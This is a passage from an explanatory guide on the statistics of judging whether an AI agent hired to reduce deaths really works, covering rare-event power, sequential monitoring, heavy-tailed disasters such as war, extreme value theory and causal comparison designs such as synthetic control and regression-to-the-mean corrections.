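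The test compares two averages, and the uncertainty in the events' average depends on how many events there are. Adding non-events makes only the other average more precise, which soon adds little power. In this simulation, a standard calculation gives a power of about 52% even with unlimited non-events. Huang and colleagues also found that a small sample of the non-events gave nearly the same power as all of them, so the overseer can save a good deal of computing by using a sample.

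The region's result has the same limit. Comparing the 31 deaths in the agent's year with the 200 in the previous five years gives an estimated fall of 22.5% in annual deaths, with a 95% range from a fall of 47% to a rise of 13%. The width of that range depends on the two death counts, not on the 4 billion miles that residents drove that year, although the overseer needs the mileage to check whether traffic changed.

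Putting agents in more regions helps because it adds deaths to the comparison. Ten regions would record as many deaths in six months as one region does in five years. But the regions may share a bad winter or fuel price, so ten regions provide somewhat less than ten times the evidence of one.

### What zero deaths can prove

Some agents will have targets for events so rare that none are counted. The risk may still be above zero, and the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If no events occur over some amount of exposure, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three events per that amount of exposure. The rule follows from the Poisson distribution, where the probability of no events when m are expected is e^(−m). That probability falls to 5% when m is about 3.

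The best-known application is *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered 1.3 million miles at the time.

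Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that self-driving cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Even a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over that distance and have only a 9% chance of having none. If one death occurred, the distance needed for the same conclusion would rise to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a 20% improvement with 80% power would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance, roughly what the example region records in three years. Those three years are fewer than the region's 4.6 because Kalra and Paddock allowed 5% false positives and used a simpler formula. They also called their estimate optimistic, since it treats the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million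 miles between 1994 and 2013.

In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020) objected that RAND and others had used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using an exact Poisson method, he found that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China would need to drive only millions of miles, though a fleet in Sweden, where roads are safer, would need 1.9 billion. He is right about small counts, but RAND's estimates of billions of miles come from calculations involving dozens of deaths, where the normal approximation works reasonably well. Most of the gap arises because Young asked how far a fleet with between zero and ten fatal crashes must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers by any margin. RAND's own estimate for a fleet with no deaths was also in the millions.

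Showing that an agent has made a rare disaster rarer can take decades. Suppose a serious tunnel fire happens once every 20 years on average. Even if the agent has no effect, there is a 78% chance that five years will pass without one. By the rule of three, the overseer would need 60 years without a serious fire to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 20 years. That record still wouldn't show how many people the next fire might kill.

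### Picking the best of many agents

Suppose 20 similar regions each hire an agent, and none of the agents has any effect. The chance that all 20 miss the target is 0.885^20, or about 9%, so there is about a 91% chance that at least one hits it. On average, two or three will. If the supplier advertises its best region, the buyer sees an impressive result that chance alone would usually produce.

The overseer can correct for this by making the standard stricter. If each region had to get down to 23 deaths or fewer, the chance that any of the 20 useless agents passed would be about 5%. But an agent that truly cut deaths by a fifth would pass only 6% of the time. It is better to use the first year to choose candidates, then test them on a new year at the original standard, which a useless agent will again pass only 11.5% of the time. The overseer also needs a list, made at the start, of every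 region where the supplier is running an agent. Otherwise nobody can tell how many other agents failed.

Even when there is only one agent, the verdict should depend on how plausible success was beforehand. If 100 out of 1,000 agents cut deaths by 20% and the rest do nothing, about 55 of the working agents and 104 of the useless ones will hit the target in one year. An agent that hits the target therefore has only about a 35% chance of actually working, up from 10% before the test.

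That figure uses only the fact that the agent met its target of 32 or fewer deaths. The overseer also knows that the count was 31. This is weaker evidence than meeting the target suggests, because the target is also met in years with as few as 25 deaths, which would be much stronger evidence of a real effect. A count of exactly 31 is 2.95 times as likely with a working agent as with a useless one. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this likelihood ratio gives odds of about 1 to 3, or a probability of about 25% that the agent works.

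The prior of one in ten is an assumption, and people will disagree about it. Someone who thinks half of such agents work would put the probability that this one works at 75% after the same year. The disagreement matters less as evidence builds up. Even someone who started at 10% would put the probability at about 78% if the agent passed the 4.6-year test.

### What happens when people keep checking the count

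People will look at the figures before the 4.6 years are up. The agent's dashboard may show them every day, and its supplier will want to announce success as soon as they look good. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect of checking repeatedly with an ordinary 5% test. If there is no real difference, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% with five checks, 19% with ten and 25% with 20, and it keeps rising towards 100% as more checks are made.

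A rule that stops counting as soon as the event rate looks low enough is less reliable when events are rare, because long quiet stretches are normal early on. In simulations reported in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), this rule wrongly concluded that the rate was low in 78.6% of runs, even though events occurred at twice the rate that counted as low.

Pocock's remedy was to fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each. With ten checks, each needs a level of about 1% to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. He illustrated this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the researchers had planned five checks. At the last check, the difference was significant at the usual 5% level but not at the 1.58% level that five checks require, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

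Researchers who monitor vaccines need to check much more often, because each week's delay exposes more people to a possible side effect. Many use the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe how it works:

1. Before starting, the researchers choose a false-positive rate and the number of expected events at which monitoring will end.
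2. At each check they compare c, the events so far, with μ, the number expected if the vaccine is harmless. They calculate μ − c + c × ln(c/μ), which measures how much better a changed rate fits the data than an unchanged one. If c is below μ, the score is zero.
3. If the score reaches a critical value, usually between 3 and 4, they report a possible problem. If not, they continue to the limit.

The critical value accounts for all the checks together. To find it, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues simulate, for example, a million monitoring periods in which the vaccine has no effect (*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, 2023). They record the highest score in each period and choose the value that only 5% of those scores exceed.

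To look for a fall in deaths, the overseer would reverse the direction of the test and recalculate the critical value. With 40 deaths expected and 31 recorded, the region's score is 1.1, which is too low to pass even a single test at the 5% level. If the agent really cuts deaths by a fifth, the score will grow by about 0.86 a year on average and take around four years to reach 3.5.

The original version is useful too, because an agent might make the roads more dangerous. According to Kulldorff and Silva, a test that runs until 50 events are expected has an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in risk. When it detects the increase, it does so after about 20 expected events on average. The region would reach that number in six months, so the overseer can often detect serious harm years before confirming a modest benefit.

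MaxSPRT belongs to a family of methods that have worked well in practice. From 2007, researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American monitoring network, checked weekly for side effects of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. After about 43,000 doses, they detected roughly twice the expected risk of fever-related seizures, according to *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*. CDC, the US public health agency, reported in 2008 that a follow-up study had found 9 seizures per 10,000 children with the combined vaccine and 4 with separate injections. The agency then stopped preferring the combined vaccine. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026) describes monthly checks with MaxSPRT.

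These methods correct for repeated checks but not for a bad baseline. Schuemie and colleagues tested this with 93 medical problems that swine flu vaccine was not believed to cause, such as a bruised toe. Comparing vaccinated people with records from the previous year, they got false alarms for 28.0% of the problems without correction and 18.3% with MaxSPRT. When they also used the other problems to estimate the bias in the comparison, the figure fell to 5.4%. The overseer could similarly run the same test on regions that have no agent and see how often it indicates a success.

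Changes in record-keeping can cause such a bias. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (2013) reports that in an early trial of the Datalink's method, an older whooping cough vaccine looked less likely to cause seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had suggested the opposite. The researchers found that recorded seizure rates had been rising, most likely because data collection had improved.

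Revisions to the count can also produce a false verdict. In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro (2026) simulated vaccine monitoring in which three recorded events later turned out to be mistakes. False positives rose from 4.8% to 17.0%. Setting a margin for three such errors in advance brought the rate back to 4.7% but delayed the verdict. A claimed fall in deaths can be wrong because some deaths are still awaiting a coroner's decision, so any check before the count closes needs a similar margin.

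### Tests that allow a check at any moment

Newer methods, called anytime-valid tests, let the overseer check continuously and stop at any time, without setting a limit beforehand. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) presents one developed at Netflix to catch software changes that increase crashes or support calls.

The test works like a series of bets. The overseer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the agent has cut deaths by 20%. The balance grows steadily while nobody dies and drops by a fifth with each death. If the agent has no effect, these gains and losses cancel out on average, and the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The overseer can therefore check the balance as often as they like and accept the claim as soon as it reaches $20.

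After one year and 31 deaths, the balance would be $2.95, which equals the likelihood ratio. A working agent would have about an 80% chance of reaching $20 within five years. A single test with the same false-positive rate would need only 3.6 years, so being free to check at any time adds more than a year to the wait. If the overseer doesn't know what size of effect to expect, they can use Lindon and Kallus's method, which spreads the bet over many possible sizes. The method can also compare two streams of events directly, such as deaths in regions with and without agents.

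The guarantee depends on the model of chance being right. If deaths vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, a useless agent will reach $20 more often than the guarantee allows. *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts* (2026) offers an anytime-valid test for overdispersed data, and finds that the usual large-sample approximation gives too many false positives when counts are sparse.

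A contract with a fixed end date needs a different betting strategy. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that the best one comes from the most powerful single test on the final date. At each moment, the balance depends on how likely a useless agent would be to pass that test, given the deaths so far. If there have already been too many deaths to pass, the balance falls to zero and the overseer can reject the claim early. The overseer can accept it only at the deadline, because more people could still die before then.

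## Judging outcomes dominated by a few large disasters

Road deaths mostly happen one or two at a time. Floods, tunnel fires and wars are harder to judge, because one event can kill more people than all the others in a century. Suppose the example region also asks an agent to reduce deaths from disasters, which come in four sizes and strike at random:

| Deaths in one disaster | Average frequency | Average deaths per year |
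|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once a year | 10 |
| 100 | Once in 10 years | 10 |
| 1,000 | Once in 100 years | 10 |
| 10,000 | Once in 1,000 years | 10 |

These disasters kill 40 people a year on average, as many as the roads do, but the records usually show fewer. About 90% of decades pass without a disaster of either of the two largest sizes, and those decades average about 20 deaths a year. After allowing for chance variation in the smaller disasters as well, the recorded average is below 40 in about 85% of decades and about three-quarters of centuries. If the overseer knew the true average and used it as the baseline, an agent that did nothing would appear to have cut deaths by at least 20% in 79% of decades.

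### Power laws and the tail exponent

In the table, a disaster ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. This is a simple version of a power law, in which the probability that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^a

for any x above a minimum size m. The number a is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. If a is 2, a disaster ten times as deadly is a hundred times as rare, so the largest disasters add little to the total. If a is 1, as in the table, each tenfold step adds the same number of deaths. Below 1, each step adds more than the one before.

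With an exponent of 1 or less, the average is finite only because a disaster can't kill more people than exist. The average therefore depends heavily on the maximum possible size of a disaster, and the overseer has probably never observed one that large.

Wars seem to have a tail exponent below 1. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted a power law to the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that caused at least 7,061 battle deaths. He estimated an exponent of 1.53, which is equivalent to a tail exponent of 0.53 because his formula gives the probability of each size, not of exceeding it. At 0.53, wars above a given death toll are only 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll. To show how strange such distributions are, Clauset imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would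 be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

### Fewer disasters or fewer deaths

An agent that prevented every 10-death disaster in the table would cut the number of disasters by 90% but deaths by only 25%. If it instead halved the frequency of the 10,000-death disasters, the number of disasters would fall by less than 0.1% and deaths by 12.5%. The overseer could confirm the first reduction within a few years but would need thousands of years of disaster counts to detect the second.

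A supplier can therefore truthfully report far fewer disasters even when the expected number of deaths has hardly changed. Whoever sets the target should specify whether it is for the number of disasters or for expected deaths.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62% of that year's battle deaths. Without that war, the number of conflicts would have been only 1.5% lower, but battle deaths would have been less than half as high.

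### Has war declined?

The longest-running argument about a trend in rare disasters concerns war. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over history, and that the decades since the Second World War have been a "long peace" between the major powers. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes a similar claim that the historian Henry Buckle made in 1858, 56 years before the First World War. Buckle cited Britain's recent period of nearly forty years of peace as evidence that war was clearly declining.

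Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, objected that the peace was too short to show anything. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least 5 million were 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one was unremarkable. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of having none in a given sixty years is about 52%.

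Pinker adjusted past death tolls for world population growth, which makes old wars look larger. When Cirillo and Taleb did the same, the average gap fell to 35 years and the chance of a quiet sixty years fell to about 18%. Sixty quiet years would still be weak evidence of a decline. Clauset objects to the adjustment because it assumes that wars grow in proportion to the world's population, and he sees little evidence for this. The better measure depends on the question. Deaths per person are the natural measure of an individual's risk of dying in a war, but they can fall while wars kill as many people as ever.

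In an analysis first published in 2018, Clauset tested whether the long peace could be due to chance. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of wars. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories in which the odds of a war being large never changed, keeping the date of each war but drawing its size at random from the whole record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939.

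That 62% is the chance of a quiet stretch somewhere in the record. The chance is lower for a period chosen in advance. If each of the 24 large wars was equally likely to start in any of the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer starting in the last 64 is about 10%. But nobody chose the dates of the long peace in advance, and a period that starts just after the outbreak of the deadliest war is bound to look peaceful. The right figure is probably between 10% and 62%, and in any case is too high to establish a decline.

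Clauset also estimated how much longer the peace would have to last to be distinguishable from chance. He assumed that a large war would keep starting every 12.8 years, and ran the simulation forward until 95% of the no-change histories had more large wars than the real world would, which took about 100 more years. In an interview for Nautilus, *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years, and says that a model with information about who fought and why might need less time. If there were no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter, but Russia's war in Ukraine, with at least 94,700 deaths in 2025 alone, has already ruled out that scenario.

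In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion from nearly the same data. They looked for a change point, a date when the distribution of war sizes shifted. For each possible date, they fitted one distribution to the wars before it and another to the wars after it. The two together fit best when the date was 1950, the start of the Korean War. According to Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, Nygård said that wars since Korea had killed a quarter as many people as those before it.

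This method will pick a date even if nothing changed, as Cunen's doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales* (2018), explains. The researchers therefore also estimated the size of the change, and found that the size a war must reach to be in the top quarter fell significantly. The date is much less certain. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* describes an earlier analysis by the same group that pointed to 1965, and Cunen's thesis presents the work as a way of generating hypotheses. Fagan and colleagues (2019) used different methods in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* and also found changes around the two world wars.

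The two sides disagree less than it seems. Nygård and colleagues used the sizes of all the wars, so their test has more information than a count of wars above one cutoff. Clauset accepts that there may have been a change, but not a dramatic one. The typical large war may well have become smaller since 1950, but that is weak evidence about the chance of another war on the scale of the Second World War, which caused over 600 times as many battle deaths as Clauset's cutoff. He estimates that, if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one such war in a century is 43%.

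### How long a trend in hurricane losses would take to appear

In *It's Later Than You Think*, Pielke describes a 2011 study he did with Ryan Crompton and John McAneney. They assumed that a published projection of how climate change would alter Atlantic hurricanes was correct, and calculated how long it would take to detect the change in American hurricane losses. They first adjusted those losses for changes in society, such as growing wealth along the coast.

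The answer ranged from 120 to 550 years, depending on the climate model, and was 260 years for an average of 18 models. Pielke expects a change to take longer to show up in damage than in the climate itself, because more things affect damage. For example, a hurricane that hits Miami costs far more than an identical one that hits empty coast.

On these projections, the danger changes throughout the 260 years, and an insurer that waited for proof in its losses would charge the wrong price for generations. Similarly, an agent could make hurricanes less deadly without anyone being able to confirm it from the death toll. The overseer has to reject the claim that the death toll proves the agent's success, but rejecting it doesn't mean the agent failed.

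### Estimating disasters larger than any on record

Extreme value theory is a way to estimate the risk of events larger than any yet seen. It relies on a mathematical result that, for many distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same formula. Cirillo and Taleb used this method to study war.

The analyst first chooses the threshold. If it is too low, ordinary events distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few events are left. A common check is to calculate, for many possible thresholds, how far the events above each one exceed it on average. In a power law, this average rises in a straight line as the threshold increases, so the analyst looks for the threshold where the plot becomes straight. Cirillo and Taleb chose 25,000 deaths, which left 331 conflicts.

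The next step is to fit the excesses with the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding the threshold by more than w is

P(excess > w) = (1 + ξw ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how large the excesses typically are. The shape ξ describes how heavy the tail is, and a positive ξ equals 1 divided by the tail exponent. Cirillo and Taleb estimated σ at about 90,600 deaths and ξ at about 1.5, which gives a tail exponent of about 0.67.

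The analyst can then extrapolate by putting larger values of w into the formula. About 15% of conflicts above the threshold should kill more than a million people. About 0.7% should kill more than 100 million, which exceeds the roughly 73 million killed in the Second World War, the deadliest conflict in the data.

Taken literally, the formula also implies that one such conflict in 2,400 would kill more than 7.2 billion people, the world's whole population in 2015. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale so that 7.2 billion became infinity, fitting the distribution on the stretched scale, and converting the result back. With past tolls adjusted to the 2015 population, the conflicts above their threshold had killed 17.7 million people on average, about half the estimated true average of 36.9 million. The table of disasters had a similar shortfall.

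### Measuring an agent's effect on extreme events

Extreme value theory describes how bad disasters can get, but not whether an agent made them less harmful. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data*, combine it with methods for estimating causal effects. Their example is the effect of infrastructure investment on economic loss from hurricanes, where each hurricane's severity is a combination of wind speed, rainfall and storm surge.

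The average benefit of the investment might grow without limit as hurricanes get worse, so the overseer divides it by severity raised to some power, such as severity squared if losses grow with the square of severity. This scaled benefit approaches a fixed number as severity increases. To estimate that number, the overseer takes the average scaled benefit among the severe hurricanes on record, adjusts it for differences between places that did and didn't invest, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on how heavy the tail of severity is. To predict the benefit in hurricanes beyond some higher level of severity, the overseer multiplies the result by that level raised to the same power.

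The method needs several assumptions:

- The researchers have measured everything that affects both who gets the treatment and how large the losses are.
- Severity follows a power law and does not depend on the treatment or on the characteristics of the place.
- Losses grow as a known power of severity, and slowly enough for the average to be finite.

The assumption about severity suits an agent that builds flood defences, because a sea wall doesn't change the storm, but it doesn't suit one that prevents tunnel fires from starting or growing. Even with flood defences, the overseer should compare places that are similarly exposed, because storms are worse on the coast than inland. Tan and colleagues also needed a stricter assumption about the tail to prove how quickly their estimates improve with more data.

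The method generally had smaller errors than standard methods on simulated data where the right answer was known. It still did well when the stricter assumption didn't hold, though more data sometimes made its errors larger.

They then used 2,894 real measurements of waves and storm surges off south-west England, with an invented treatment and invented losses. They made their estimates from 1,000 of the measurements and calculated a benchmark from the other 1,894. In four versions of the test, the benchmark was between 0.13 and 0.20. Standard methods gave estimates between 7.9 and 41.9, while the better of the two new estimators gave between 0.13 and 0.43. That is a large improvement, but in one version the new estimator's result was still more than three times the benchmark. The benchmark relied on the same theory about the tail, so the test can't show whether the theory holds for storms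 worse than any in the data.

### When extrapolation fails

Small errors in the estimated shape of the tail become large errors when we extrapolate far beyond the data. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of the shape parameter ξ has a standard error of 0.12. If we move ξ by two standard errors in either direction and keep the scale parameter σ fixed, the predicted share of conflicts that kill more than 100 million people ranges from 0.3% to 1.3%. Their estimate used 331 conflicts, and an estimate for a region that might have only ten serious floods would be less certain.

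Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of ξ barely changed when they switched between high and low estimates of death tolls, even though individual tolls can be very uncertain. For example, historians' figure of 13 million deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. ξ also stayed above 1 in more than 99% of 100,000 trials in which they randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold.

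The definition of an event can matter more. Historians often treat the Mongol invasions, which lasted for generations, as one conflict, and this combines many smaller events into a single enormous one. A flood that crosses three counties could likewise count as one disaster or three, so the parties have to set the counting rule in the contract before the flood happens.

The most serious problem for an overseer is that extrapolation assumes future disasters will come from the same process as past ones. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have killed anyone in Australia, while a war today could spread worldwide. An agent is supposed to change the process, and it may affect small and large disasters differently. Suppose it builds levees that stop every ordinary flood, and people then build houses behind them. The record will show fewer floods and a lighter tail,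 but a flood that overtops the levees will kill more people than before. To estimate that risk, the overseer needs evidence from after the levees were built, such as how close water has come to the top and how many people now live behind them.

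## Estimating what would have happened without the agent

An overseer who has waited long enough to rule out chance still has to estimate how many people would have died without the agent. That estimate is most reliable when nobody could choose where and when the agent worked.

### Choosing the regions by lottery

Suppose 34 regions want an agent and the national government draws lots to pick 17. Before the agents start, the two groups of regions differ only by chance, including in ways nobody has thought to measure. Anything that makes the whole country's roads safer that year will affect both groups. If the groups' death counts then diverge, the cause is either the agents or luck, and the overseer can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

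If regions average 40 deaths a year and all have the same underlying danger, nine regions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in deaths within a year. Real regions differ in danger, and if the variance between their true averages is also 40, the overseer needs about 17 in each group. Pairing regions with similar records and drawing lots within each pair would reduce that number.

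When the number of units is small, random assignment can produce unbalanced groups. At one clinic in the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinical officers with the language model saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24. At another clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. This imbalance probably explains why the raw failure rates were slightly lower without the model, while the adjusted rates were lower with it.

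A lottery also works only if one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. The Kenyan researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician could not realistically switch between working with the model and without it, and might apply its advice to other patients. Even so, 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups, and the researchers had to exclude them.

### Staggering the start

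Governments that won't go without an agent for years may still agree to wait their turn. In a staggered rollout, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, every region gets an agent, in an order chosen by lot. With 12 regions, three might start immediately and three more every six months. In the first six months the overseer compares three regions that have an agent with nine that don't, then six with six, then nine with three. The comparison ends after 18 months, when every region has an agent.

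The overseer has to separate the agent's effect from changes over time, because most of the months with an agent come late in the trial, when cars are newer and the weather may be different. Comparing regions within the same months does this if outside changes affect all the regions alike. A common mistake is to treat regions that started early as a stable comparison for those that start later. If the agent's first pedestrian crossings take a year to build, the early regions may still be improving when the later ones start, which would make the agent's effect in the later regions look smaller than it is.

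The order in which regions get the agent also has to be random. Otherwise, officials would naturally start with the regions with the worst recent records, which would probably have improved anyway. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a randomised stepped-wedge trial of an AI system that predicts cardiac arrests in hospital wards. The trial has no results yet.

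### Switching the agent on and off

If only one region has an agent, the overseer can toss a coin every week to decide whether the agent is on or off. Technology companies call this a switchback test and use it for changes such as new delivery prices, which affect a whole city at once. The overseer compares the weeks with the agent on to the weeks with it off in the same region, so differences between regions don't matter.

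Comparing weeks with the agent on and off works only if its effect disappears soon after someone switches it off. Traffic-light timings and police patrols can change back within a day, but a new crossing stays in place. Suppose the agent truly cuts deaths by 20%, from 40 a year to 32, and half of that benefit carries over into the weeks when it is off. Deaths would then run at a yearly rate of 32 in the "on" weeks and 36 in the "off" weeks, and the agent would appear to have cut them by only 11%. The overseer can discard data from the first few days after each switch, but this doesn't remove the effect of lasting changes such as a new crossing.

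Switching the agent on and off also doesn't solve the problem of having too few deaths to compare, so a single region would still need about nine years with the agent on and nine with it off to detect a 20% cut in deaths. Twenty regions that switched independently would collect the same evidence in less than a year. For a single region, switching is more useful for outcomes that can be measured every day, such as ambulance response times.

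### Comparing changes in two places

Often nobody has randomised anything, and the overseer arrives after the agent has started. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the agent's region with the change elsewhere. Suppose deaths fell from 40 to 31 in the agent's region and from 50 to 45 in a neighbouring region without an agent. The neighbour's deaths fell by 10%, so we would expect 36 deaths in the agent's region without the agent, and the estimate is that the agent prevented five deaths.

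The overseer could also subtract the neighbour's drop of five deaths from 40, rather than taking off 10%. The expected number would then be 35, and the agent would get credit for preventing four deaths. Percentages usually make more sense for deaths, because a national improvement such as better brakes tends to save more people where more are dying. The parties should choose a method before they see the result.

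Either version assumes that deaths in the two places would have risen or fallen at the same rate without the agent, which economists call parallel trends. Analysts usually check whether they did so in earlier years. That check is weak with about 40 deaths a year, because analysts with five yearly counts can estimate the region's own trend only to within about ten percentage points a year in either direction. If the region's deaths were already falling 7% a year faster than its neighbour's, the check would usually miss it. Over the three years from the middle of the baseline to the agent's first year, that difference would add up to an apparent cut of about 20%, even if the agent did nothing.

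### Building a comparison from several regions

The agent's region may not resemble any single neighbour. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several, such as 50% of one region, 30% of another and 20% of a third. Evaluators choose the weights so that the average follows the agent's region as closely as possible before the agent starts. If the two then diverge, the gap is the estimated effect. The Peterborough assessors did something similar with individuals when they matched each prisoner with ten others.

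The best-known example concerns a tobacco-control programme that California began in 1989. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) built a synthetic California, a weighted average of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut whose cigarette sales had closely matched California's for almost two decades before that. By 2000, annual sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one.

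The method depends on the past match continuing, and it works best with a long, steady record. Cigarette sales barely vary by chance because they involve millions of purchases, but road deaths in one region vary more. With eight comparison regions and only five yearly counts to match, the analyst can probably find weights that reproduce much of the random variation in those counts. The match will look excellent, but that variation won't repeat the following year, and any resulting gap will look like an effect of the agent.

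### How much one region can prove

Standard statistical software can give a dangerously confident answer when only one region has an agent. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment with no effect, using 100 untreated units and between one and five treated ones. A common test that should produce false positives 5% of the time did so in the following share of cases:

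| Treated units | False positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

The test estimates how much treated regions vary from the differences among them. With only one treated region, there are no differences to measure, so the formula sets the variation to zero. In the simulation, the true variance of the estimated effect was about 99 times the formula's estimate. Adding comparison regions doesn't help, because the error comes from having only one treated region. The same error occurs in difference-in-differences with the usual clustered standard errors, which Alvarez and colleagues advise against reporting for a single treated cluster.

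The overseer has to estimate how much the death rate in the agent's region normally varies. One option is to use the variation among the comparison regions, which assumes that the agent's region is equally variable. That assumption fails for a small rural region, whose death rate varies more from year to year. The other option is to use the region's own past, which assumes that its variability hasn't changed and requires many more than five years of data.

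A placebo test is a simple version of the first option. The overseer pretends that each comparison region in turn had the agent, repeats the whole analysis, and ranks the results. The California study did this with 38 other states, and none showed as large a change as California by the researchers' preferred measure. If the ranking were random, California would come first among the 39 states 2.6% of the time. With eight comparison regions, the example region would come first by chance one time in nine, or 11%. The test needs at least 39 comparison regions to meet the 2.5% standard, however many lives the agent saved.

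### Before and after

The most common approach, and the weakest, is to compare a region's results from the year it used the agent with its earlier results and attribute the whole difference to the agent. The easiest error to miss here is regression to the mean. Regions usually act after bad results, and unusually bad results tend to be followed by better ones even if nothing is done.

The overseer can calculate how much of a fall to expect. Suppose the region got its agent because 52 people died there last year, while similar regions average 40. Some of the 12 extra deaths reflect a real difference between regions and some are bad luck. The expected number for the next year, with no action, is

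group average + B ÷ (B + W) × (last year's count − group average)

where B is the variance between regions' true averages and W is the variance due to chance within one region. If B is 40, and W is also 40 because deaths roughly follow the Poisson distribution, the region should keep half of its excess:

40 + 40 ÷ 80 × 12 = 46

We should therefore expect deaths to fall by six, from 52 to 46, even without an agent. If the contract set a target 20% below last year's 52, an agent that did nothing would have about a 30% chance of meeting it. With a target 20% below the expected 46, the chance would be about 12%. A longer record also reduces the problem. If the region had averaged 52 deaths a year over five years, the same method would predict 50 for the next year.

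British speed cameras are the classic case. The national programme generally allowed local partnerships to install a fixed camera only where several fatal or serious crashes had happened in the previous three years. The rules therefore selected places that had recently been unlucky as well as dangerous. The official four-year evaluation, published in 2005, reported that 42% fewer people were killed or seriously injured at camera sites, after allowing for the national trend.

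In an appendix to the evaluation, the researchers used essentially the method above to correct for regression to the mean at 216 urban sites. Fatal and serious crashes at those sites had fallen by about 55%. The researchers attributed roughly 35 percentage points of this to regression to the mean, 9 to the general trend, and about 10 to the cameras.

The cameras were still worth having, although the original claim was badly exaggerated. For every 100 crashes before the cameras were installed, about 56 would have happened afterwards without them, and about 46 happened with them. That is a cut of nearly a fifth, as large as the one the region wants from its agent.

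### The 100,000 Lives Campaign

In December 2004 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a non-profit organisation led by Donald Berwick, set out to prevent 100,000 deaths in American hospitals within 18 months. About 3,100 hospitals joined and agreed to adopt some or all of six practices, such as measures against infections and rapid response teams for patients who suddenly get worse. In June 2006 the institute announced that the hospitals had saved about 122,000 lives.

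The campaign had compared the number of deaths in its hospitals with the number expected at their 2004 death rates, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Later that year Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two leading patient-safety researchers, praised the campaign for mobilising so many hospitals but objected to its estimate of lives saved. The estimate had no comparison group, hospitals supplied their own figures, and death rates might have fallen without the campaign. They also doubted the evidence for rapid response teams.

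A randomised trial published in 2005 assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce such a team or to carry on as before. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined, with no significant difference between the groups. If researchers had only compared the hospitals with teams before and after the change, they could have credited the teams with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere.

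Berwick and two colleagues replied that the campaign had never claimed sole credit, and that the 122,000 included the effects of other national and local efforts to improve care in the same hospitals. They also defended rapid response teams as a reasonable step on the evidence available. Their first point is fair, but it means that the figure can't be used to work out how many people would have died without the campaign, although it may describe how much hospitals improved.

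### What is different about an AI agent

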